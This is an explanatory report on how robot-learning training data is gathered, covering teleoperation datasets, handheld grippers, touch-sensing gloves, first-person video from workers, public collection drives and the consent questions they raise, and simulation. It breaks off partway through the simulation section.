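Moving a robot means transporting it, recalibrating the cameras and making the new place safe, so collectors record many attempts in one place before they move. In TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (roughly, "120 yuan a day to be a robot's teacher"), a collector in Beijing says that 200 recordings of a simple task can take an afternoon, while a hard task can take a week. The training data therefore shows the same table and lighting hundreds of times, and the policy's success rate falls when the room changes.

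Most of the open datasets were attempts to fix this. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment pooled existing data from 21 institutions, covering 22 kinds of robot, in a common format. It has grown from 1.4 million trajectories to 2.4 million, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). But each contributor had used only a few scenes, and most of the trajectories last less than five seconds. Some came from scripted robots rather than human operators.

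DROID used one type of robot but moved the robots often, collecting data in almost twice as many scenes as the whole Open X-Embodiment pool had at the time. Khazatsky and colleagues report that policies trained with DROID did 20% better on average than those trained with earlier large datasets, across six tasks in four locations. Moving the robots so often limited the total to 350 hours in a year, or about 19 hours per robot.

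For the 2025 dataset AgiBot World, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and its partners instead brought more than 100 identical two-armed robots to one site and built imitation homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices around them. The dataset has 2,976 hours but only 106 scenes. It also includes longer tasks, such as making coffee. About 1% of the data consists of attempts in which the operator dropped something and recovered, labelled with the cause. Bu and colleagues found that a policy pretrained on AgiBot World scored 0.77 on familiar set-ups and 0.67 on altered ones, while the same model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment scored 0.47 and 0.38. The test tasks came from AgiBot World, which favoured the policy pretrained on it. Both policies scored about 0.1 lower on altered set-ups, so the larger dataset improved performance but did not remove the sensitivity to change. For the 2026 edition,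 AgiBot has operators follow a less fixed routine and lets them see from the robot's viewpoint.

The first RoboMIND dataset had 107,000 trajectories from four kinds of robot. RoboMIND 2.0, released in December 2025, has 310,000 from six kinds of two-armed robot, divided about equally between homes and industry. It also includes touch readings and 20,000 trajectories in which the base moves as well as the arms.

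BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) presents a dataset collected in real homes in Southeast Asia rather than in a laboratory. Operators used their whole bodies to control Unitree G1 humanoids doing chores such as sweeping and restocking a fridge. The first release has more than 500 hours of data, with labels marking each step of a chore.

A company also has to check each dataset's licence. DROID's allows commercial use with attribution, AgiBot World's forbids it, and BitRobot asks anyone who wants commercial rights to contact it.

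### One robot and one person

The hours of data collected grow only as fast as the number of robots and operators. At the Shijingshan centre in Beijing, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes as China's largest, each robot has its own trainer. The centre's general manager, Zhu Kai, told the paper that even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data.

A policy trained on data from only a few operators also learns their personal habits. The collector who spoke to TMTPost often closed the gripper on nothing, and the trained robot's gripper began to twitch in the same way. When colleagues started with their hands too high, the robot trained on their data also started too high. More operators would average out such habits, but each operator needs a robot.

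China has tried to solve the problem with large centres. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports that more than 70 centres were running at the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction. Zhang also describes the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which makes the RoboMIND dataset. *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) covers Beijing's Shijingshan district.

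| Centre | Floor area | Robots | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, Shanghai | Over 4,000 m² | Over 100 | 2,976 hours in the 2025 open dataset |
| Beijing Innovation Center | Nearly 6,000 m² | Over 150 | Nearly 30,000 hours delivered to outside partners |
| Shijingshan, Beijing | 10,000 m² | Not published | Over 6 million "data points" a year |

These centres contain full-size copies of homes and shops, which are more varied than a laboratory bench but less varied than the real places. At another Beijing centre, run by Noitom Robotics, collecting data on a simple action takes three to five days. Hu Tongjie of Noitom told China News Service that, in the long run, valuable data should not depend on staged scenes.

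The work is repetitive. TMTPost's collector works from 9:30 to 6:30, with 15 minutes of rest after every 45 minutes of work, folding towels and boxes or stuffing pillows into their cases. Holding up the arms is tiring, and a loose cable or a bad network connection can ruin a recording. The manager of a collection team in Jiangsu said that its VR headsets weigh about half a kilogram, that some people can't bear to wear them for an hour, and that some had left because of dizziness. Hou and colleagues rotate their operators because tired people record worse data. Long sessions also caused the construction humanoid's motors to overheat.

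### How long 500,000 hours would take

Generalist trained its April 2026 model on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices. To collect as much by teleoperation, a centre with $R$ robots that each yield $h$ usable hours a day would need

$$\text{days} = \frac{500{,}000}{R \times h}$$

With 100 robots at four hours a day each, collecting that much data would take 1,250 days. That is almost three and a half years without a day off, or five years at 250 working days a year. To finish in one working year, the centre would need 500 robots and at least as many operators.

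Four hours is an assumption, and probably a generous one for a single shift. The centres publish totals, not hours per robot per day, so their figures can't confirm it. The official figure for Shijingshan is given in data points, without a definition of the term. For a rough check, KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* reports that nearly 100 robots produce 30,000 to 50,000 data points a day. If a data point is one trajectory and lasts 30 seconds, which Bu and colleagues call typical, each robot yields 2.5 to 4.2 hours of data a day. But AgiBot World's totals work out at an average of only 10.7 seconds per trajectory, which would give 0.9 to 1.5 hours.

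The length of the working day gives a similar range. With an hour for lunch, TMTPost's collector has about six hours at the controls, and some of that time goes to resets and failed attempts. The two operators in *Zetta-RSR* recorded three hours of data for every eight hours of work. If each robot produced three hours of data a day, 100 robots would need 1,667 days to collect 500,000 hours. At one hour a day, they would need 5,000 days. A second shift would increase the data collected per robot but not per person.

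Collecting enough data takes longer when recordings are rejected. The Beijing Innovation Center told Zhang that over 95% of its data meets the required standard, while Potter understands that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training. Both may be right, because a recording can meet the standard but add nothing new to the training data.

Zhang cites an industry estimate that China has only about 500,000 hours of compliant real-world interaction data. If each of the 70 centres had 100 robots, each producing four hours of data a day, they would record that much in 18 days. Most of the centres must therefore be much smaller or less productive than this, or very new, unless the estimate leaves out much of their data.

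## Collecting data with handheld grippers and gloves

Remote control occupies a robot for every hour of recording. A person can produce similar data without a robot by using a handheld gripper. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMI, the device that later ones were modeled on. It is a 3D-printed gripper with two soft jaws, a trigger and a GoPro camera at the wrist. To run the trained policy, the researchers fit matching jaws and the same kind of camera to a robot arm. The video therefore shows nearly the same view that the robot's camera will capture, and the robot can try to follow the gripper's path.

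### From video to robot movements

The gripper has no sensors besides those in the GoPro, so software has to work out its movements afterwards from the recording. In each new place, the collector first spends about a minute filming the scene with the gripper. A program picks out distinctive points in the video, such as corners and patches of texture, and builds a 3D map of them. When the collector then folds a towel, the program compares each frame with the map to calculate where the camera was. This technique is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). In video from a single camera, a small movement close to an object can look the same as a large one further away, so the program uses the GoPro's motion sensors to set the scale. It also uses them to fill in short stretches where the image blurs.

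Markers on the jaws show how far open the jaws are in each video frame. The distance between the markers also partly indicates grip force, because a tighter squeeze bends the soft jaws and brings the markers closer together.

At this point the path is a list of positions in the map of one room, which is no use to a robot somewhere else. Chi and colleagues therefore convert it to movements relative to the gripper. Wu, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *AIRoA-0*, which describes a recent model trained on such data, write the conversion as

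$$a_k = T_i^{-1}\,T_{i+k}$$

$T_i$ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at step $i$, and $T_{i+k}$ is its pose $k$ steps later. The action $a_k$ is the later pose as measured from the earlier one, for example "ten centimetres forward and five down". The origin of the map has no effect on it. If the whole map shifts by some transformation $G$, every pose $T$ becomes $GT$, and

$$(GT_i)^{-1}(GT_{i+k}) = T_i^{-1}G^{-1}G\,T_{i+k} = a_k$$

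To replay the movement, a robot whose gripper is at pose $P$ aims for $P\,a_k$, and standard software finds joint angles that put the gripper there.

Chi and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to turn an espresso cup and set it on a saucer. It succeeded in all 20 attempts. When they instead expressed each movement relative to the step before, which let small errors add up, it succeeded in 16. With absolute positions it succeeded in only five, probably because the map and the robot's base were slightly misaligned. The same policy worked in 18 of 20 attempts on another make of robot arm.

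Timing also needs correcting, because the image and the movement are simultaneous in a handheld recording, but a robot's camera and motors both lag. The researchers measured each delay and sent commands early to compensate. Without this step, the success rate for tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

### What collectors gain

In a 15-minute test that included resets, UMI produced more than three times as many cup demonstrations as steering a robot with a space mouse, a knob that moves in six directions. Remote control produced no successful tosses. UMI's advantage over leader arms is probably smaller, because a space mouse is a slow way to steer a robot. On the cup task, UMI was about half as fast as a bare hand.

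Robots don't always move as fast as the people who recorded the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues ran their cup, sweater-folding and dishwashing policies at half the recorded speed. In *YUBI*, Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues (2026) also slowed their robots, which have tighter limits on speed and acceleration than people do.

Collectors can feel an object resist, but only partly with a pistol grip, because their fingers are some distance from the jaws. Ohkawa and colleagues note that people squeeze too hard as a result. In their gripper, YUBI, the thumb moves one jaw and two fingers move the other. It weighs 319 grams, compared with 780 for UMI. Ten people new to both devices picked up tiny M3 nuts in 44% of attempts with YUBI and 14% with UMI.

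The equipment is cheap. UMI costs $371 including the camera, and a YUBI gripper costs under $200, without the virtual-reality headset that tracks it.

UMI is also easy to carry. Three people used it to record 1,400 cup demonstrations at 30 locations, a mix of homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places, in 12 person-hours. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two new places. A policy trained only on recordings from one laboratory failed every attempt in those places.

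Large projects don't necessarily use the freedom to record in many places. For the YUBI dataset, 363 people recorded 54,560 hours in six months, mainly at 44 fixed desks that ran day and night. That is almost seven hours of data per desk per day, or 28% of each day. The two teleoperators in *Zetta-RSR* recorded for a larger share of their working time, 37.5%, so YUBI's scale seems to come from cheap desks and long hours rather than from more data per hour of work. Buyers should ask how many places a dataset covers as well as how many hours it contains.

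### What the recordings lose

A person can move a handheld gripper into positions that a robot's arm can't reach. Both failures on the second arm in the cup test happened because joints had reached their limits. Chi and colleagues filter out demonstrations that the target robot couldn't follow, but they must first know which robot it is and where its base will stand. Ohkawa and colleagues calculated how a two-armed Franka robot would follow seven recordings of a cup task. With YUBI's support grip, which keeps the collector's hand above the jaws, the robot's arms would have passed through the table in 22% of frames, compared with 48% without it.

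Wrist cameras have a narrow view, so UMI uses a fisheye lens to capture more of the scene. When the researchers cropped its images to about the width of a phone camera's, success at the cup task dropped from 20 to 11 out of 20. In long tasks, the images from two wrist cameras could often come from more than one step, so Wu and colleagues trained their model to predict which stage it had reached. The robot also needs a gripper that matches the recording device. *HandUMI* (2026), which presents a device worn on the hand, notes that each new robot gripper requires new tips for the recording device.

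Chi and colleagues measured an average error of 6.1 millimetres in tracking and 10.1 millimetres in the position of one gripper relative to the other. That is accurate enough for handling a towel but not a small connector. The software sometimes loses the path altogether when the wall is blank, the hand moves fast or someone has moved objects it has mapped. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites a finding that less than 60% of original UMI recordings survive processing. On the benchmark in *OpenJaws* (2026), the original software recovered 37% of the path on average.

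Several newer designs use a virtual-reality headset to track controllers fixed to the grippers. In a test kitchen, Ohkawa and colleagues got a position for at least 99% of frames this way, compared with 85–87% for camera tracking, though their cameras lacked UMI's motion sensors. But during one 3.6-second stretch, the headset's position readings were off by up to 129 millimetres while its status signal showed normal tracking, so a filter that relies on that signal would keep the faulty data. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports an error of 3 millimetres with head-mounted cameras and also replays every recording in simulation as a check.

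Having only two jaws also limits the tasks a gripper can do. It can't turn a screw between fingertips, and Ohkawa and colleagues list tight cable insertion and handling fragile materials as still difficult. Of the ten tasks Wu and colleagues tested, the model did worst on one involving earbuds. It scored 30%, despite having more practice recordings for that task than for any other.

### Adding robot data

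The usual remedy is to pretrain on handheld data and then post-train on recordings from the robot itself, which show its reach, delays and camera views. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* first gave all grippers the same orientation convention, so that the same numbers meant "forward" in both human and robot data. It then added the movements of the robot's base and waist, which a handheld gripper can't record. About 85% of the examples sampled in post-training came from Xiaomi's own robots. Generalist used far less robot data, about one hour per task.

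Wu and colleagues used no robot data. They pretrained on 16,151 hours of YUBI recordings and post-trained on 3 to 26 hours of handheld demonstrations per task. On a Franka robot at a site that was not in the data, the model averaged 78% over ten tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. The best of four other models averaged 27%. On towel folding, with 3.3 hours of demonstrations, the scores were 73% and 22%. All five models were post-trained on the same demonstrations, so the gap reflects their designs and pretraining. The test shows that a robot can perform tasks without robot data in training if it has the same gripper and cameras that the collector used. *HandUMI* reports weaker results for towel folding without robot data, where one model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and another in 7 of 20.

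These rates are too low for a household product. 钟宸 (2026), in *手持数据撑不起后训练？启元机器人探出了另一条路*, puts the threshold for commercial home use at 95% task completion and notes that quality problems often restrict handheld data to pretraining. The article describes SteerUMI, a system from the Chinese company Qiyuan that aims to make such data good enough for post-training. Handheld recordings also contain no examples of a robot making a mistake and recovering. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise Open X-Embodiment, told IBM that models will still need a large amount of robot data to learn fine control.

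### Gloves and exoskeletons

Training a robot hand with fingers requires recordings of finger movements. *Tactus* (2026) lists three ways to get them: a camera alone, a camera with an exoskeleton, or a camera with a sensing glove. An exoskeleton is a jointed frame worn over the hand or arm, with sensors that record the angle of each joint. Some designers give it the same joints as the robot hand, which restricts the wearer to movements the robot can copy. Gloves are softer and interfere less. The Tactus glove has 16 motion sensors and measures force at 47 places, but someone still has to convert the movements of a human hand to those of a robot hand with different proportions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have built a wristband that tracks muscles and tendons by ultrasound and leaves the fingers bare (Ngowi, 2026, *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures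 into robot training data*).

According to China News Service, the Noitom centre in Beijing uses more than 20 infrared cameras to track markers on a glove to within a fraction of a millimetre, while pressure sensors record the grip. Tracking this precise works only inside the ring of cameras, which limits the variety of the data.

### Recording touch

Like a teleoperated robot, a handheld gripper records touch only if it has touch sensors. Most gloves measure pressure at many small points. The glove in *Ego2Real* (2026) has 1,123 of them. To turn their readings into a force, the wearer presses on a calibrated force sensor, and the researchers fit a straight line:

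$$F = \alpha \sum_{n=1}^{1123} \tau_n + \beta$$

Here $\tau_n$ is the reading at point $n$, $F$ is the force in newtons, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fitted constants. A total reading of zero counts as zero force. The method assumes that every point responds equally, and it measures only the force straight into the surface, not the sideways drag of an object starting to slip. *exUMI* (2025) describes another kind of sensor for handheld grippers, in which a small camera films a gel pad on the fingertip as it deforms. The whole device costs at least $698.

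The *Ego2Real* glove takes 125 touch readings a second and the camera takes 30 images, so the researchers pair each image with the nearest reading, which is at most four milliseconds away. This leaves about three-quarters of the touch readings unused and can miss a brief knock between frames, so a supplier should keep all the readings.

Touch data was scarce before gloves became common. In 2021, Hao-Shu Fang began building the RH20T dataset at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, using teleoperated robots. It has more than 110,000 sequences covering about 150 tasks, such as cutting vegetables and plugging in USB cables. The data includes force, touch and sound, and each sequence comes with a video of a person doing the same task. Fang told IBM that he now prefers to put sensors on people as they work, because collection would scale much faster that way.

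Most datasets that include touch are small so far. Ohkawa and colleagues compared collections made with UMI-style devices and found that nearly all those with touch or multi-fingered hands had fewer than 10,000 demonstrations. They blame fragile sensor pads and expensive hardware. *TouchAnything* (2026) offers 20 hours of recordings across 208 tasks, and *TouchScale* (2026) has 500 hours, from gloves with 880 sensing points each. Sensor layouts differ between gloves, which makes it hard to combine the datasets or match them to a robot's fingertips. *TouchAnything* also uses its recordings to train software that estimates touch from ordinary video. These estimates could add touch to far larger collections, though with some errors.

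### Scale in 2026

In 2024, the original UMI dataset had 12 hours of recordings. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that by November 2025 the company had 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. A centre with 100 teleoperated robots, each yielding three hours of data a day, would need almost five weeks to record 10,000 hours.

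| Collector | Device | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Wearable devices | Over 500,000 | Generalist |
| Xiaomi | UMI grippers and first-person cameras | Over 100,000 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| AI Robot Association and Toyota, Japan | YUBI grippers | 54,560 | Ohkawa and colleagues |
| GenRobot | Handheld grippers with touch sensors | Over 13,000 | Wu and colleagues; Ohkawa and colleagues |
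| Simple AI | HiFi-UMI grippers | 2,000 | *HiFi-UMI* |
| TouchScale | Gloves and cameras | 500 | *TouchScale* |

Touch datasets are usually small, and GenRobot's collection is the main exception. GenRobot's and Simple AI's collections are both open. Wu and colleagues are also releasing the 16,151 hours of YUBI data they trained on, less than a third of the total that Ohkawa and colleagues report for the same gripper.

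## Collecting first-person video of people at work

A head-mounted camera leaves both hands free, so a person can produce data while doing an ordinary job. With a handheld gripper, a collector has to fold a towel using two plastic jaws. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (roughly, "Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"; 易, 2026) describes a sewing-machine operator under the name Zhang Li, whose factory gave its staff small cameras on headbands. She flattens, folds and stitches cloth as before, and the camera films her hands.

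First-person video, also called egocentric video, is one of the fastest-growing kinds of robot data. It lacks a record of actions. To supply one, developers can estimate how the hands moved or train a network to compress the change between two frames into a short code.

### Recovering the movements of a hand

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study from NVIDIA, estimated hand movements. Software first works out the path of the camera with SLAM, the mapping technique that handheld grippers also use. A second program finds each hand in the image and estimates the pose of 21 points on it, including the wrist. These poses are relative to the camera, which moves whenever the wearer's head turns. To remove the head's movement, the researchers combine the two estimates:

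$$W^t = T^t H^t$$

$T^t$ is the pose of the camera in the room at time $t$, $H^t$ is the pose of the wrist relative to the camera, and $W^t$ is the pose of the wrist in the room. The training target is the wrist's movement since the start of the action chunk, $(W^0)^{-1}W^t$. Handheld gripper data uses the same relative form.

Both estimates contain errors. A single camera shows the direction of a hand much better than its distance, and NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that training on single-camera video can cause a robot to overshoot or undershoot its target. Errors in the camera's pose also carry over to the hand. A one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the estimated position of a hand half a metre away by about 9 millimetres. An error that varies from frame to frame looks like a movement the person never made. When a fold of cloth covers the fingertips, their estimated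 positions are only guesses.

Better equipment reduces these errors. For *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple used the company's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. The headset's several calibrated cameras track every joint of each hand during recording. Zheng and colleagues added *EgoDex* to their much larger and noisier collection to provide some accurate examples. Better software helps too. NVIDIA has released a hand-tracking model called EgoHand, which it trained with data from Noitom Robotics, the company that tracks gloves with infrared cameras in Beijing (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026).

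### Mapping a human hand to a robot hand

A robot hand has different proportions and joints than a human hand, so the next step, called retargeting, is to find robot joint angles that match the human pose. Zheng and colleagues used a program that searches for the closest match within the joint limits of the Sharpa hand, which has 22 independent ways to move. An exact match is usually impossible, and even a small mismatch can make a grasp fail, as when the thumb stops two millimetres short of a card.

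The researchers compared three training targets. When they trained the robot only on wrist movement, it often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in those positions often produced implausible joint angles and unstable grasps. Retargeted joint angles gave the most consistent results. A supplier who delivers only wrist paths therefore leaves out much of the data needed to train a robot hand with fingers.

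Human video also lacks the robot's joint positions, which robot policies normally receive as input. Zheng and colleagues substituted a placeholder that the model learned during training.

### Latent actions

The other approach avoids hand tracking altogether. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, compare many versions of it. The standard version trains two networks together:

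$$z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = F(o_t, z_t)$$

The first network, $I$, takes two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and produces a short list of numbers, $z_t$, called the latent action. The second, $F$, takes the first frame and the latent action and predicts the second frame, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$. Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Since $F$ already has the first frame, $z_t$ needs to contain only what changed, such as the corner of a towel rising. The list has to be short, because a long one could contain a copy of the second frame. Bu, Hu and colleagues got the best average results with 32 numbers.

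The first network can then label any amount of video with these codes. Developers train a vision-language model to predict the codes from an image and an instruction, then use robot recordings to teach it which motor commands to give. Latent actions can therefore reduce the robot data a model needs but not eliminate it, because the codes do not specify motor commands.

The main advantage of latent actions is that footage without hand labels becomes usable. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) pretrained a model on 200 hours of first-person video from three collections, with a code for every 0.2 seconds. A version that used hand poses instead needed a replacement for the 20 hours from Ego4D, an older collection that lacked the labels. NVIDIA's DreamDojo model used latent actions on a larger scale, as labels for about 44,000 hours of video, according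 to MANUS, a maker of motion-capture gloves.

The weakness is that a code describes whatever changed in the image, whether or not the hands caused it. The image also changes when the worker glances up or a colleague reaches across the table. A code taken every 0.2 seconds can also miss a brief slip. Across three simulated benchmarks, Bu, Hu and colleagues got average success rates from 64% to 73% depending on how they computed the codes. The two lowest scores came from measuring the motion of pixels directly. Four quick checks of code quality could rule out poor methods but couldn't reliably identify the best one, so a developer has to train a policy and test it to find out.

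### Ordinary internet video

Ordinary internet video is harder to use than video from a worn camera. To turn a pixel into a direction in space, software needs the measurements of the lens. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025), a collection of factory video, supplies these for each worker, but a YouTube cooking video seldom includes them. The camera may also stand across the kitchen, where the hands look small and the view is very different from a robot's. Editors cut between angles, which interrupts the motion the software tracks, and they tend to remove fumbles that a robot could learn from.

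Even video from worn cameras may not suit robots if people collected it for another purpose. Hoque and colleagues point out that Ego4D doesn't include hand poses or focus on handling objects. *HubEgo-100K* suggests that unlabelled footage could still be used to train the part of a model that processes images, or to train a model to predict video. This can help a robot recognise a towel and anticipate how it will fall, but the robot then has to learn more from robot data than it would with labelled footage.

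### EgoScale

The EgoScale dataset has 20,854 hours of video from 9,869 places, covering 6,015 tasks. That is about two hours per place, compared with 28 hours in the teleoperated AgiBot World dataset. Shops and consumer goods account for a fifth of the video and homes for less than a tenth. Much of the rest shows trades such as clothing, repairs and food.

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then post-trained each model on teleoperated demonstrations of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. They used 20 demonstrations for the shirt task and 100 for each of the others. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished attempts, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to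 0.71 with 20,000.

The researchers also tested how well each model predicted hand movements in videos it hadn't seen. The error fell very steadily as the amount of data grew:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

Here $L$ is the average squared error and $D$ is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as hours, but this must be a mistake, because the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. If $D$ is in thousands of hours, the error is a plausible 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. In either unit, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, so each additional hour helps less as the dataset grows. Zheng and colleagues see no sign of diminishing returns, but this is true only per doubling. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours improved accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but required ten times as much additional video.

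The error on human video closely tracked the robot's scores, which is useful because a developer can measure this error without running a robot. However, the evidence comes from only five dataset sizes and at most a few dozen attempts per task for each model.

EgoScale also needed its small matched set, in which people and the robot did similar things in similar scenes. The set has about 50 hours of data from people and four from the robot. It covers 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human attempts and five teleoperated robot attempts at each. The people wore the gloves and wrist trackers that operators use to steer the robot. The researchers trained the model on the large video collection, then on this set, and then post-trained it.

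The matched set helped most clearly when robot data for a new task was very scarce. With one robot demonstration, the model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the video or without the matched set failed. The successful model's training for these tasks went beyond the single robot demonstration, since it also received 100 matched human demonstrations for the shirt and for each of the three bottles, and the matched set already contained folding motions. When 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task were available, the video alone beat the matched set alone on most tasks, and the two together did best.

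The Sharpa hand is similar to a human hand, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* limits its conclusions from EgoScale to such hands. Zheng and colleagues achieved gains of more than 30 percentage points on two tasks with a three-fingered Unitree G1, but only after adding recordings from that robot to the matched set. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, the model that came out of this research, under a licence that allows commercial use, and recommends it for material handling, packaging and inspection.

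### GR00T 2

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, its world-action model, on 9 November 2026. 易 reports that average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the first-person video in pretraining from none to all 403,000 hours.

This is good evidence that the video helps, but "progress" includes partly finished attempts, so the share of tasks the robot completed is probably lower. The model with no first-person video already reached 50%. It had earlier training to build on, since Docca notes that NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, the company's family of video-prediction models. 易 adds that the gain also depended on extracting movements from the video and aligning them with the robot, so buying 400,000 hours of raw footage and skipping those steps would probably not produce the same 20-point gain.

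GR00T 2 can also learn a particular task from people. After watching human demonstrations but no teleoperated ones, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts. The model still needed general movement data from that robot. On 50 tasks that the target robot had never done, the average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Docca gives a more flattering figure for the tests with no demonstrations, 40 of the 50 tasks, because it counts every task the robot completed at least once.

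Five demonstrations totaled less than three minutes of robot data, so the tasks were short, averaging under 36 seconds each. 易 cautions that NVIDIA chose the tests itself and that the model has not yet been proven over long periods in complex factories.

NVIDIA used only part of its collection for GR00T 2. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that the whole collection, called Human-1M, contains a million hours and that the company has released a tenth of it. The released part includes written descriptions and continuous head and hand tracking, which spares users much of the work of recovering movements. For Dyna-2, the startup Dyna Robotics trained models on amounts ranging from 1,000 hours up to a million. According to gmagazine, it found that the improvement from more data carried over to data from robots the models hadn't seen.

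### The collection drives

Companies are now recruiting the public to reach these amounts. 易 gives figures for the largest drives:

| Organiser | Method | Scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com | Its own JoyEgoCam cameras in logistics, shops, neighbourhoods and homes | Goal of 10 million hours in two years, with up to 600,000 people | April 2026 |
| Figure | Index, an app that pays people to film housework | 37.5 million clips from 112 countries | October 2026 |
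| Mifeng | Its own MEgo devices, which the public can rent | Over 1 million hours and 20,000 devices | August 2026 |

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has the most ambitious goal, which is to collect ten million hours of video from 600,000 people. That is only about 17 hours each, or two working days. The hard part is equipping and supervising so many people and processing what they record. Ten million hours is still only a little over 1% of the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap.

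Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, launched the Index app in August 2026. Its founder, Brett Adcock, told a company meeting that people had downloaded it more than 1.26 million times. Adcock counted 37.5 million clips rather than counting hours, which makes the total hard to compare with others. The clips would last 625,000 hours if they averaged one minute, but only about 104,000 hours if they averaged ten seconds.

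Mifeng (觅蜂), a spin-off from the robot maker AgiBot, runs a gig-work service called Mifeng Pai. People rent a camera, choose a task and are paid for the recording time that passes review. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, has proposed replacing special cameras with a smartphone hung from a bracket round the neck.

Recording more people doesn't necessarily add variety. Mifeng reports just over 500 kinds of task, so its million hours come to about 2,000 per task, while EgoScale has about 3.5. The two may define a task differently, but a gap this large suggests much more repetition in Mifeng's data. Smaller collections can be lopsided too. Mopping floors takes up 47% of the 120 hours in Humaid's *EgoViz 120* (2026). Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing one video 100,000 times might add up to 100,000 hours but would add hardly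 any useful information. Li favours first-person video for pretraining, followed by new data from robots at work.

### What the camera misses

As she sews, Zhang Li feels whether two layers of cloth are aligned and whether the stitches are drifting, and she adjusts the pressure of her fingers. The video shows her fingers on the cloth but not how hard they press or whether the cloth is about to slip. Two seams can look identical on camera even though she held the cloth tightly for one and loosely for the other. 易 concludes that a robot could watch thousands of hours of sewing and still not be able to sew a garment by itself.

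Even better hand tracking would not reveal how hard a worker presses, because a finger resting on a table and one pressing hard on it can have almost the same pose. Touch-sensing gloves can provide some of the missing force data, but workers may find them harder to wear all day than a camera.

In sewing, a fault becomes visible only after the needle has made the stitch. Buyers who want to automate work that people do largely by feel should therefore expect a robot to learn only the order and rough shape of the movements from first-person video, and budget for robot or touch data to cover the rest.

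### What the people filmed are told

Zhang Li's factory offered its workers a small hourly bonus for wearing the camera during normal work, and soon nearly all of them did. 易 writes that many didn't care where the video went or what it was for. Their agreement to wear a camera falls well short of informed consent to train a machine that might one day do their job. Workers may also find it awkward to refuse a device that their employer hands out.

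Users of Index and Mifeng Pai have more choice, since they sign up themselves and decide what to film. But a camera worn in a kitchen also records the rest of the household, who may not have agreed to be filmed.

Subcontracting makes consent harder to check. An order for data can pass through several firms before it reaches the person who wears the camera, and any of them can lose the record of what that person agreed to. A contact at a labour agency told Huxiu of an idea to have people in certain "confidential institutions" wear cameras while they worked. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and it is unclear whether any such arrangement exists.

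Humaid sets out clearer terms for EgoViz 120. The camera wearers were trained operators who consented to the recording and its public release, and software blurred their faces and those of people in the background. Consent to release matters because publication is hard to undo. Build AI sorts Egocentric-100K by factory and worker number, so anyone with access can load all the published video from one worker. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence lets companies use and redistribute the files. A worker who later objected could ask Build AI to delete the video, but would have no practical way to reach everyone who had already downloaded it.

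## Generating data in simulation

A physics simulator records the exact motor commands, object positions and contacts at every instant, which a head-mounted camera can't do. Ye and colleagues point out that once developers have built the scenes and tasks, an extra hour of data costs little more than the computing time. Developers have taught robots to walk in simulation even though simulators only approximate real physics. That inaccuracy causes much more trouble when a robot has to handle objects, as does the difficulty of getting a simulated robot to succeed at all.

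### Walking

Most walking robots learn by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require human demonstrations. The policy tries something, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. According to Understanding AI, the humanoid maker Figure described training its Figure 02 robot this way in March 2025. Engineers built a virtual copy of the robot and had it attempt to walk millions of times, which gave them "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". They then installed the policy on the physical robot, which was able to walk.

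No virtual copy is exact. The real floor may be more slippery, or the real motors weaker. Developers therefore use domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's properties from one attempt to the next. Training then searches for the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\,\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

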